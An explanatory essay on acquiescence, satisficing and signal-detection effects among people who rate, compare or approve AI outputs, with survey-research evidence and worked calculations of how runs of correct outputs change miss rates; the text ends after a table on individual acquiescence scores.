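# Acquiescence and response-set bias in people who judge AI outputs

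## What response sets are, and how people are asked to judge AI outputs

A response set is a tendency to answer questions in a certain way regardless of their content. The best-known one is acquiescence, or yes-saying, the tendency to agree, confirm or approve whatever the question. Psychologists found response sets in people taking exams and personality tests, and survey researchers found them in people filling in questionnaires. AI companies now depend on similar answers. They pay people, or ask their users, to label, score, compare, review and approve what AI systems produce. These people, all called "raters" here, often face the same question many times.

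Suppose a company hires a rater to check a chatbot's answers. The screen shows a user's question, the chatbot's answer, and the question "Is this answer correct?" with yes and no buttons. By the end of the afternoon the rater has judged two hundred answers, most of them correct, so yes was usually the right choice. The rater chose yes after a careful reading in some cases. In others, the rater may have chosen it because yes had been right the last thirty times, or because they tend to say yes when unsure. The company's records don't show the reason for each yes. Habitual yeses are a problem if they approve flawed answers, and the most important question is whether a long run of correct answers makes the rater more likely to miss the next flawed one.

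### Response sets and acquiescence

The American psychologist Lee Cronbach set out the idea in a 1946 paper, "Response Sets and Test Validity". Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* reports the definition of a response set as a habit or passing disposition that makes a person answer test items differently than if the same content came in another form. Researchers can therefore look for a response set by changing the form of a question, keeping its content the same, and seeing whether the answers change. Cronbach's 1950 follow-up paper dealt more with what test designers could do. They could choose a form of question that leaves less room for habit, rewrite the instructions, or measure each person's response set and correct the score for it.

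Cronbach studied acquiescence in true-false exams in 1942, a little before the general term "response set" appeared. A student who knows the material marks a true statement "true", but so does a student who knows nothing and habitually marks "true". False statements therefore separate the two students better than true ones, because the habit produces a wrong answer on them. Similarly, a careful rater and a rater who approves everything give the same answer on a correct AI output, so nobody can tell them apart until they rate a flawed one.

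According to Messick, people acquiesce mainly when they lack knowledge or certainty. If that holds for raters, they will acquiesce mostly on difficult outputs, where a company most needs a real judgment. Messick describes about a dozen response sets, which include favouring the middle or the extremes of a scale, guessing freely or leaving blanks, and being consistently stricter or more lenient than others about what counts as acceptable.

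It is less clear how much a response set depends on the person and how much on the occasion. Messick cites a 1960 study in which people who acquiesced on personality questionnaires tended to be extroverted, expressive and impulsive, which points to temperament. But he also describes response sets that last for only one test or session. An employer could measure a stable tendency once for each rater and adjust for it afterwards, but would need to monitor raters as they work to catch a tendency that grows during an afternoon.

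### How people answer a question, and how they cut corners

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four stages. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) applied these stages to attitude questions: people interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use them to form a judgment, and turn the judgment into a response.

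The scheme also fits raters, except that survey respondents mostly search their memory at the recall stage, while raters also have to read the output and perhaps a source. Suppose a chatbot writes a good paragraph on the Thirty Years' War but dates its end to 1649 instead of 1648. The rater first has to understand what "correct" covers and whether one wrong date counts. The rater then recalls the date or looks it up, weighs the error against the rest of the paragraph, and has to fit "nearly all right" onto a yes or no button. Things can go wrong at any stage, and even an honest, hard-working rater can press the wrong button because the instructions didn't explain how to treat small errors.

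Satisficing means doing less than this full work and settling for an answer that is good enough. The psychologist Jon Krosnick took the word from Herbert Simon's work. *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) applied it to survey answers, and Krosnick developed the theory in a 1991 paper. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes satisficing as a matter of degree. People who satisfice weakly go through all four stages carelessly, while those who satisfice strongly skip recalling and judging, the middle two, and pick an answer that looks reasonable from the wording alone. One easy way to do that is to accept whatever the question asserts, so satisficing offers an explanation of acquiescence that doesn't assume a yes-saying personality.

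Krosnick also describes how weak satisficing can favour the first plausible option. People who consider an option tend to look for reasons in its favour, and since most options on a questionnaire are sensible, they find one or two reasons and stop. A fluent chatbot answer seems especially easy to accept in this way. A rater might check two facts, find both right, and accept the answer without checking a date that is wrong.

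In Krosnick's account, satisficing is more likely when a task is hard, ability is low or motivation is low, and fatigue reduces motivation. All of these conditions can occur in rating work. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which introduces survey research to the makers of AI training data, points out that a survey asks many different questions and then ends, while labelling usually means judging one similar item after another, often until the rater chooses to stop. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a set of teaching slides, suggests that this repetition may make labelling even more prone to fatigue and boredom than surveys are. That is a reasonable expectation, though practice could also make raters more accurate.

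### The forms in which people judge AI outputs

The afternoon rater gives yes/no verdicts. Chatbot users do something similar when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. Developers can count such verdicts to evaluate a model, or train on them directly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training models with human judgments, mentions algorithms designed for these one-directional signals. Acquiescence takes its simplest form here, and its effect depends on how the question is worded. A habit of saying yes makes a rater approve flawed answers if the question is "Is this answer correct?", but flag good ones if it is "Does this answer contain an error?" The format also has an advantage. Eckman and colleagues report from survey research that a separate yes/no question for each option makes people consider each one, whereas people given a list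 to tick tend to choose the first one or two reasonable options and neglect the rest.

In a second form, people rate their agreement with a statement, such as "The response follows the user's instructions", on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". This suits evaluations that average the opinions of many users. Krosnick identifies agree/disagree, true/false and yes/no questions as the formats open to acquiescence; across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. An evaluation made up entirely of favourable statements would therefore tend to overrate the model.

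Rating scales, such as a score from 1 to 5 for quality, contain no assertion to agree with, but they are open to other response sets. One rater uses only 1 and 5, another stays near the middle, and a third uses 4 to mean "no complaints" while a fourth uses it to mean "excellent". How much harm this does depends on how the scores are used. Developers can turn scores into training data by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. If the same person scored both answers, that person's general leniency largely cancels out, though a rater who gives every answer a 4 produces no usable pairs. Leniency still affects the result when a company averages the scores and reports that its model received a 4.3.

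The main judging task in chatbot training is choosing between two outputs. A rater sees answers A and B to the same prompt and says which is better, and sometimes by how much. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to "A won" or "B won" and use it to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. The reward model's scores then guide the chatbot's training. The public website Arena uses the same kind of comparison to evaluate models against each other.

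A comparison has the advantage of giving raters nothing to say yes to. Test designers had long recommended forced-choice questions over true-false ones for a similar reason. A rater can still habitually choose the answer on the left, or judge by the opening lines of each answer, a tendency that Lambert lists among the known biases in preference data. These habits have the most influence when the two answers are nearly alike, as they often are. Even when raters are careful, the winning answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

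In accept-or-correct review, software suggests a label and the rater confirms or changes it. In an example from Eckman and colleagues' slides, a table of a company's carbon dioxide emissions shows 533 for one category in 2020. Below the table, the rater reads that the figure is 523, according to the AI, followed by the question "Is this correct?" and a box for entering the right number. The rater can accept the wrong figure with a click, but has to find the right one and type it in to correct it.

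In accept-or-correct review, answering "no" brings extra work, so even a rater with no general habit of agreeing has a reason to approve. Surveys can create the opposite incentive. Eckman and colleagues note that when "yes" brings follow-up questions, some respondents learn to answer "no". The accepted and corrected labels usually become training data, so a wrong figure that raters miss is used to train the next model as if it were correct.

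The last form is the permission prompt, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) asks for approval before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked by default before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, the company made automatic review of actions the default on several paid plans, according to the trade-press article *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026).

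A careless answer can do more harm at a permission prompt than in the other forms. A company that collects labels can ask five people about the same item and let the majority outvote a careless one. Usually only one person answers a permission prompt, and the action runs as soon as that person says yes.

### Misses and false alarms

A rater who accepts or flags outputs can make two kinds of error. A miss is a flawed output that the rater accepts. A false alarm is a correct output that the rater flags. Suppose that 10 of the afternoon's 200 answers were flawed, an error rate of 5%, and that the rater did as follows:

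| | Rater accepts | Rater flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer | 4 (misses) | 6 | 10 |
| Correct answer | 182 | 8 (false alarms) | 190 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

The rater missed 40% of the flawed answers and raised a false alarm on about 4% of the correct ones, so 188 of the 200 judgments (94%) were right. A rater who pressed yes every time without reading would have scored 95% and caught none of the flawed answers. When flaws are rare, overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of a rater, and misses and false alarms need to be counted separately.

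The rater accepted 93% of the answers, and 95% were correct. Because the rater's errors partly cancelled out, a company that wanted only the chatbot's overall score would get a nearly right figure. That would not help a company that wanted to find and repair the ten flawed answers. It would help even less at a permission prompt, where a miss may mean deleted files and a false alarm wastes a few seconds.

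An approval rate alone is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that review can become habitual. That may well be right, but Anthropic also says that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of those. We can't tell whether 97% is too high without knowing how many of the commands users should have rejected.

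### Acquiescence and automation bias

Raters can also approve too many outputs because of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking it. Automation bias depends on the belief, justified or not, that the machine is probably right, whereas acquiescence is a habit of the rater that would remain if a colleague had written the text. In the emissions example, an acquiescent rater accepts 523 because the question invites a yes, while a rater with automation bias accepts it because they believe software is usually good at reading tables.

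These two raters look identical in a log of approvals, but rewording the question would distinguish them. If it reads "Is this figure wrong?", the yes-sayer tends to answer yes and starts flagging good figures, while the rater who trusts the software answers no and keeps accepting bad ones. A researcher could also tell half the raters that a person had entered the figure, which should weaken automation bias but barely change yes-saying.

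Real cases will often be mixed, and some fit neither description well. Eckman and colleagues mention surveys that remind people of the answer they gave in an earlier round. Respondents tend to say that the old answer still applies, even when it needs updating, because keeping it is easier than replacing it. No machine's authority is involved. The same paper lists incentives, belief in authority and mental shortcuts as possible reasons why raters accept suggested labels, and calls for experiments to find out which matter.

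Of these tendencies, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions only automation bias among its main demands on human overseers, as Langer, Lazar and Baum describe them. People who oversee high-risk systems should stay aware of their tendency toward this bias, override outputs when necessary and be able to stop the system. An overseer could heed that warning and still say yes out of habit. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to study such overseers. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell flawed outputs from correct ones, from criterion, which is how much evidence the person demands before flagging an output. The afternoon rater's four misses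 could come from low sensitivity or a high criterion.

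## Why a run of correct outputs might change the next judgment

According to signal detection theory, a rater who does everything right can still miss most flaws when flaws are rare. A run of correct outputs is evidence that flaws are rare, so a sensible rater may miss more of them after a run, even if they aren't tired, bored or in the habit of saying yes. Tiredness, boredom and habit could also increase misses, but they should produce different patterns of misses and false alarms.

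### Sensitivity and the threshold

Suppose a single number can represent how suspicious an output looks to a rater. Correct outputs vary in how suspicious they look, since a true claim can be surprising and a real citation can be obscure. The model assumes that the numbers for correct outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those for flawed outputs follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a higher mean, d', which is the rater's sensitivity. At d' = 0 the two distributions are identical and the rater can only guess. At d' = 2 they still overlap, so some flawed outputs look less suspicious than some correct ones.

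The rater flags every output whose number is above a threshold, called the criterion. Raising the criterion produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a higher d'.

The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Take an output with evidence x. The height of the flawed curve at x, divided by the height of the correct curve, is exp(d'x − d'²/2). If p is the error rate, the odds of a flaw before reading are p/(1 − p), and multiplying these odds by the ratio of heights gives the odds that this particular output is flawed. Flagging is the better choice when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives:

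threshold = d'/2 + ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give an equivalent rule for people who work with automatic alerts. They measure the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, so their rule has no d'/2 term.

For a rater with d' = 2 who treats both mistakes as equally bad, the best threshold is 1 when half of the outputs are flawed, because the logarithm of the odds against a flaw is zero. The rater then misses 16% of flaws and raises false alarms on 16% of correct outputs. If the share of flawed outputs falls to 2%, the odds against a flaw are 49 to 1, the logarithm of 49 is 3.89, and the best threshold rises to 1 + 3.89/2, or about 2.95. The rater now misses 83% of flaws, even though d' is still 2.

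That performance is the best available given how the two kinds of mistake are weighted, even though it looks terrible. Among 1,000 outputs, 20 are flawed. With the old threshold of 1, the rater would miss about 3 of them and wrongly flag about 155 correct outputs. With the new one, the rater misses about 17 and wrongly flags about 2, so the total number of mistakes falls from roughly 159 to 18. Someone who accepted everything unread would make 20 mistakes, so careful reading prevents only about 2.

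It is often unrealistic, though, to assume that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. If a miss does 49 times as much harm, that ratio cancels the odds, so the threshold goes back to 1 and the miss rate returns to 16%. That threshold also produces the 155 false alarms. A ratio that large is plausible at a permission prompt.

Sensitivity also matters, because the formula divides the logarithm by d'. At a 2% error rate and equal costs, a rater with d' = 3 misses 42% of flaws, while one with d' = 1 misses practically all of them. The rarity of flaws therefore has the most effect on outputs that are hard to judge.

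Real people probably move their thresholds less than the formula recommends. Meyer and Kuchar cite studies of quality control, dental images and military target detection in which people adjusted too little for the payoffs and for how common signals were. A rater with d' = 2 who moved the threshold only halfway from 1 to 2.95 would miss 49% of flaws. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) likewise note in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that people do not easily adapt to payoffs. Telling raters that misses are serious may therefore offset the effect of rarity less than an employer hopes.

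### What a run teaches the rater

So far the rater has known the error rate, but someone starting work on a new chatbot has to estimate it. Suppose this rater begins with a flat prior, treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n outputs that all turn out to be correct, the expected error rate is 1/(n + 2), which is 50% before the first output, 20% after 3 and about 2% after 50. If d' = 2 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the chance of missing a flaw in the next output starts at 16% and rises to 38% after 3 correct outputs, 58% after 10 and 83% after 50, so much of the increase comes early.

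This calculation requires the rater to know that the earlier outputs were correct. A programmer who runs the suggested code and sees it work learns this, at least roughly. A person who labels summaries for a company may never hear whether a verdict was right. If such a rater judges 50 correct outputs without feedback and keeps the starting threshold of 1, they will wrongly flag about 8, so they will not see an unbroken run of correct outputs. If they trust their own verdicts, they will estimate an error rate of about 17% and miss 41% of later flaws, half the share missed by a rater who knew the outputs were correct.

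Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, that people searching for rare targets shifted their criterion more when they learned after every item whether they had been right.

The flat prior also makes the rater's estimate unusually sensitive to a few outputs. For someone who already knows the true status of 200 outputs, 10 of them flawed, three more correct outputs lower the expected error rate only from 5.45% to 5.37% and raise the miss rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If an experienced rater reacts strongly to a run of three, they are doing something other than learning a fixed error rate.

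Raters may suspect that the rate of correct outputs has changed, as it could after a company updates its model. In *Sequential effects*, Yu and Cohen give a Bayesian explanation of this kind for why people respond to chance runs in random sequences. Or raters may give old outputs too little weight. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* describes people whose predictions kept drifting towards recent outcomes although the true probabilities stayed fixed, and explains the drift by the mental effort of keeping precise beliefs. A rater like this would keep learning from short runs, however experienced they were.

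### Reading less carefully

The learning described above moves the threshold of a rater who still reads everything, but a run of correct outputs might also lead the rater to read less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and decides how long to spend on each. In its main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it means losing 600 minutes later. The best checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. By this formula, the worker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, about 4 minutes if 2% are, and none if fewer than 0.85% are.

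When the error rate drops from 10% to 2%, the share of errors this worker misses rises from 8.5% to 42%. Yet the share of all drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%, because there are fewer errors to miss. This exact balance depends on Lijo's assumption about how detection improves with time, and the share drifts under other detection curves he tried.

Attention can also fall during a run for reasons that have nothing to do with the run. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), busier teams check fewer drafts because each minute of review delays other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, finds complacency where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A rater near the end of a long run may have more work waiting. The kind of flaw found earlier could matter too. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection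 times*, people gave up sooner on displays without a target when they had found targets quickly on other displays. A rater who has caught only obvious errors may likewise come to spend less time checking each output.

Reading less lowers a rater's sensitivity to flaws, but its effect on false alarms depends on how the rater saves effort. Skimming every output makes flawed and correct ones harder to tell apart. If sensitivity (d') falls from 2 to 1, with flawed and correct outputs equally common and misses and false alarms equally bad, both error rates rise from 16% to 31%. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on monitoring tasks, attribute a rise in both to lost sensitivity, whereas a stricter criterion for calling an output flawed brings more misses and fewer false alarms.

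Skipping produces a more confusing pattern. A rater with a threshold of 1 who accepts half the outputs unread, and judges the rest as well as before, misses 58% of flaws and raises false alarms on only 8% of correct outputs. An analyst who calculated d' from those rates would get about 1.2 instead of 2. The analyst might also infer a stricter criterion from the false alarms alone, though the rater still applies the same standard to the outputs they read.

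### Habit, reversal and constant yes-saying

A rater may also accept the next output because they have just accepted the last ten. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a physical version of this habit, in which people searching for rare targets get used to making the "absent" response and make it too quickly. *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices* attributes the habit to past choices themselves, with confident choices having more influence. On that view, a run of outputs that are easy to judge should create a stronger habit than a run the rater is unsure about.

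Habit depends on the rater's own string of answers, whether or not those answers were right. Researchers could therefore separate habit from learning by alternating "Is this answer correct?" with "Does this answer contain an error?" A rater who sees only correct outputs would then have to alternate between yes and no. The habit of pressing one button would have little chance to form, but the rater could learn that flaws are rare just as before.

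Some theories predict that raters will flag more outputs after a run of correct ones. Under the gambler's fallacy, people expect chance to even out, so after several correct outputs a flaw seems due. Suppose the true error rate is 20% and a run makes the rater expect 30%. If d' = 2 and the rater weighs misses and false alarms equally, misses fall from 38% to 28% and false alarms rise from about 5% to 8%. *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies* (Rabin and Vayanos, 2010) presents a model in which people expect a reversal only after short runs. If the run continues, they conclude that something about the source has changed and start to expect more of the same. A rater might then flag more outputs after three correct ones and fewer after thirty, and a study that averaged over both might find no effect.

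*Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (Dorst) argues that this switch can be rational for someone unsure how the sequence arises. The switch may matter little for AI outputs, since *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) found that people expected streaks to reverse for dice but hardly at all for AI forecasts.

Contrast also predicts more flags, because an ordinary summary may look poor after ten excellent ones, even if the rater doesn't believe an error is due. The effect should therefore depend on how good the earlier outputs were, and a run of barely acceptable ones should produce little of it.

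If a rater's acquiescence is constant, a run of correct outputs should not change the next judgment. A yes-sayer asked "Is this answer correct?" might set the threshold for reporting a flaw at 2 when 1 would be best, and so miss 50% of flaws and wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs. Those rates would be the same on the first output and the fiftieth. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise models a person's general tendency to accept or reject AI advice as a shifted criterion. A researcher who tested raters only after a run would find many misses and could easily mistake them for an effect of the run.

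The table gives the main predictions for how a rater will judge the output after a run, compared with that rater's judgments before the run. The predictions apply when "yes" means accepting the output.

| Account | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned error rate | More | Fewer | Same | Believing that the earlier outputs were correct |
| Withdrawn attention | More | More with skimming, fewer with skipping | Lower | Reading less of each output, or fewer outputs |
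| Habit of repeating an answer | More | Fewer | Same, or lower if the rater answers before reading | The rater's own recent answers |
| Gambler's fallacy or contrast | Fewer | More | Same | Expecting a reversal, or comparing with better outputs |
| Constant acquiescence | Same, high throughout | Same, low throughout | Same | Nothing in the run |

Several of these effects can operate in one person. A yes-sayer can also learn that flaws are rare. Acquiescence then determines how often they miss flaws at first, and learning makes them miss more. Learning that flaws are rare and the gambler's expectation that one is due could partly cancel out.

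Measuring only how often raters are right, or how often they agree with the AI, will not distinguish between the accounts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes studies of AI-assisted decisions for relying on such measures, which can miss a change in how much evidence people require. Even counting false alarms may not help if there are almost none at the start. The ideal rater at a 2% error rate wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 correct outputs, and a drop to zero would go unnoticed. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion look the same when false alarms are this rare. Researchers therefore need a task in which people start out making a fair number of false alarms.

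### When more misses are reasonable

Missing more flaws after a run of correct outputs is reasonable if the rater has good grounds for expecting fewer flaws, weighs missed flaws and false alarms by the harm each does, and gives the outputs as much attention as that harm justifies. *Beyond AI advice* finds that leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. So a rater who misses a planted error after fifty correct outputs has not necessarily judged badly.

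The same problem affects the word "complacency". According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions generally require that a person monitors a system less than some norm demands and that failures follow. The norm has to be set independently of the failure. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator who checks as often as the risk warrants will still miss some signals.

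The clearest mistake is for a rater to let a run of correct outputs change their expectations when it carries no new information. If a rater knows that 5% of outputs are flawed and that a computer has shuffled them, ten correct ones in a row are no evidence about the eleventh. A similar mistake is to rely on a run from easier material, since fifty correct answers about capital cities are poor evidence about the next answer on tax law.

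Raters can also set a threshold for flagging errors that saves them effort but is far too high for everyone else. In accept-or-correct review, flagging an output takes the rater time, while a missed error harms the person who later uses the wrong figure. The rater's employer may have created this problem by paying per item.

Finally, the rater may trust the AI more than its record warrants. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. Once the extra undetected errors are counted, the worker loses 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes, so some excess suspicion does little harm by comparison.

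A run also has to be long to justify not checking. By the standard calculation Lijo uses, three clean outputs rule out with 95% confidence only error rates above 63%, and fifty rule out rates above about 6%. In his example, the worker would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind carefully, and find no errors in any of them, to show that errors are rare enough to stop checking.

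## Survey experiments on yes-saying and on reversed questions

A constant habit of saying yes causes as many misses on the first output as on the fiftieth, so measuring the effect of a run requires knowing how strong the habit was to begin with. Survey researchers have measured this habit for decades, mostly with questions about politics and society. Their estimates range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the wording, the subject and the people answering.

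### Opposite statements for two groups

The usual method is the split-ballot experiment. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups, give one group a statement and the other its opposite, and ask everyone to agree or disagree. Random assignment should make the two groups' opinions similar, so the share who agree with the statement should equal the share who disagree with its opposite. If the share who agree is larger, that is a sign of acquiescence.

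Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe a well-known experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. One group read that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 59.6% agreed. The other group read that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and only 43.2% disagreed. Among people who gave an opinion, a majority of each group agreed with its statement, although the two statements contradict each other.

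The gap of 16.4 points could mean that 16.4% of people agree with whatever they see and everyone else answers sincerely. It could also mean that many people lean slightly towards agreeing, so that each wording overstates agreement by about half the gap, or 8.2 points. We can't tell which from this experiment, because nobody saw both statements. The same two explanations are possible for the average gap of ten points in the studies that Krosnick reviewed.

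Kalton and Schuman also point out that an opinion has no correct answer to check against, so an experiment can show that two wordings give different results but not which is nearer the truth. Researchers who study AI raters can avoid this limit when they ask about facts. If they put a wrong date into a chatbot's answer, they can see which wording leads more raters to accept the mistake.

Opposite wordings can also differ in more than direction. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, mention the classic pair that asks whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Answers to the two versions differ, but yes-saying is a poor explanation. In the American experiments that made the pair famous, more people refused to allow something than agreed to forbid it, and yes-saying would produce the opposite pattern. "Forbid" is a harsh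 word, and some people who would not allow something hesitate to forbid it. A company that asked half its raters "Should we block this answer?" and the other half "Should we publish this answer?" could have the same problem.

### Belief in false claims

Yes-saying distorts results most when few people hold the belief being measured. If 3% of the public believe a rumour and another 10% agree with anything, a survey that counts agreement as belief will show about four times as many believers as there are.

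Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, correct one result of their 2023 article with the same title and stand by its main findings. For the 2023 article, they ran six surveys in the United States and China, with 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. For each question, they randomly assigned each person to see either the original statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its denial. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people seemed to hold the belief when they could express it by agreeing with the statement than when they had to disagree with its denial.

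Some of the gaps were very large. In one survey, 64% agreed with a statement that the FBI's director had alerted Congress to new emails just before the 2016 election, but only 22% disagreed with a statement that he had not. Apparent support for using a little violence to make sure votes are counted correctly was 24% with one wording and 12% with the other. The gap also appeared when respondents were paid for correct answers, which suggests that a bonus for accuracy may not stop yes-saying among a company's raters.

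Hill and Roberts checked whether the bias arose because the paired statements were not true opposites. They separated out 35 questions in which they had done little more than add or remove "not". The average bias on these was 8.9 points, slightly larger than the 7.3 points on the looser pairs.

The size of the effect also depends on where researchers find their respondents. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed the American rumour questions and reran them, with some newer ones, on two online panels. The average gap was 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 points in a new sample from the same platform, and 4.9 points on a larger panel with a better record for quality.

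Random clicking alone wouldn't produce these gaps. People who choose "true" half the time, whatever the statement, will appear to endorse a claim 50% of the time under either wording. They inflate the apparent number of believers in a rare rumour, but equally in both versions. A gap appears only if careless people favour "true" over "false". A panel can have both random clicking and a bias towards "true", but a reversed question detects only the bias.

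If we treat the gap as the share of answers given without regard to content, we can roughly illustrate the effect on raters. The rater with d' = 2 and a threshold of 1 misses 16% of flaws. If 4.9% of this rater's answers to "Is this answer correct?" were automatic yeses, the miss rate would be 20%, and with 11.7% it would be 26%. This increase matters, but it is small compared with the 83% of flaws that the same rater would miss after learning that only 2% of outputs are flawed. However, the gaps come from surveys about political rumours, and paid raters who judge hundreds of similar items may say yes more or less often than the survey respondents did.

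### Who agrees more, and when

Survey researchers long believed, with good evidence, that people with less education acquiesce more. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) describes a test in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. Half the respondents were asked to agree or disagree that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half were asked to choose whether men are better suited, women are better suited, or both are equally suited. In 1982, more people took the view that favoured men in the agree/disagree version. The difference was about 22 points among people who had not finished twelve years of school (54.5% against 32.7%) and about 4 points among those with more than twelve years (24.3% against 19.9%).

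In the rumour surveys, Hill and Roberts first reported more yes-saying among the less educated, but this result came from a data error. Cruz and colleagues discovered that the survey company had entered the education of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above", and that the analysis had treated this as a real number. Without those 14 people, respondents who said they had postgraduate degrees acquiesced most. Hill and Roberts published the correction and called the result surprising.

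Cruz and colleagues then tested three explanations: that highly educated people defer to researchers on details they only half remember, that they dislike admitting they are unsure, and that some of the supposed postgraduates were careless or lying about themselves. The third explanation fitted best. The link between education and yes-saying reappeared on the original platform but disappeared on the better panel. For example, one new question asked about the rumour that immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Its wording changed the answers of self-declared postgraduates by nearly 25 points on the original platform, but made no significant difference at any level of education on the better panel.

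Attention checks, which test whether people have read a short text, only partly solved the problem. Among people on the original platform who passed every check, the odd link with education was weaker but still present. On the better panel, people who passed every check still showed a gap of about five points. Employers who want to reduce yes-saying among raters should therefore look first at how they recruit them, and should not infer much from raters' degrees. They should also expect some yes-saying from attentive people.

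People seem to acquiesce more when the subject is unfamiliar. The gaps in the rumour surveys were generally larger in China than in the United States. The largest gap among the conspiracy questions was 43 points, when Chinese respondents were asked whether Barack Obama was born abroad. Many of the questions concerned American affairs, so people who didn't know the answer may have chosen "true". The two samples also differed in language and in the company that recruited them, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the larger gaps. But the pattern fits Messick's view that people acquiesce mainly when they lack knowledge.

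### Politeness, effort and ambiguity

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, list three explanations of acquiescence and find some support for each in earlier research. The first is that some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction. The second is that some defer to the researcher, because they see the researcher as an expert of higher status who seems to believe the statement. The third is that some are satisficing, which means making only enough effort to give an acceptable answer.

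A fourth possibility is that the respondent is doing nothing wrong. If the instructions don't cover small errors, a rater might agree that a paragraph with one wrong date is accurate, because nearly all of it is, and later agree that it is inaccurate, because of the date. These answers look like yes-saying even though the rater means both. Disagreement can be just as ambiguous. Saris and colleagues note that someone who is always happy might disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because "generally" is too weak. Similarly, a rater who finds a response excellent could disagree that it is "fairly helpful", and the company would mistake the answer for a complaint.

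These explanations call for different remedies. A clear rule about small errors should remove most of the ambiguity, but it wouldn't help with a rater who has stopped reading. Shorter shifts might reduce satisficing, but they wouldn't change anyone's temperament. Deference should depend on who seems to endorse the statement, so raters may acquiesce more if they think their employer built the AI and is proud of it. Politeness towards an interviewer can't explain all of the effect, because the effect also appears in online surveys with no interviewer.

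People can lean toward agreeing with survey statements without having a habit of saying yes. Zena (2021) gave a personality test to 703 Americans online and scored their answers from −3 for "strongly disagree" to +3 for "strongly agree". The average was 0.34, slightly on the side of agreement, but many of the statements were flattering, and people may have agreed because the statements were true of them or because they wanted to look good. On 15 pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I tell the truth" and "I tell a lot of lies", the average fell to 0.03. Putting "strongly disagree" at the top of the list of answers instead of the bottom made no significant difference, so a habit of picking the top option didn't explain the result.

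### An acquiescence score for a rater

A split ballot measures yes-saying in a group. To measure it in one person, a researcher has to give that person both statements. Suppose a rater judges ten chatbot answers, of which eight are correct and two are flawed. For each one the rater says whether they agree that "This answer contains no factual error" and, at another time, whether they agree that "This answer contains a factual error". The results are as follows:

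| Answers | Agrees there is no error | Agrees there is an error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 correct | Yes | No |
| 2 correct | Yes | Yes |
| 1 flawed | No | Yes |
| 1 flawed | Yes | Yes |

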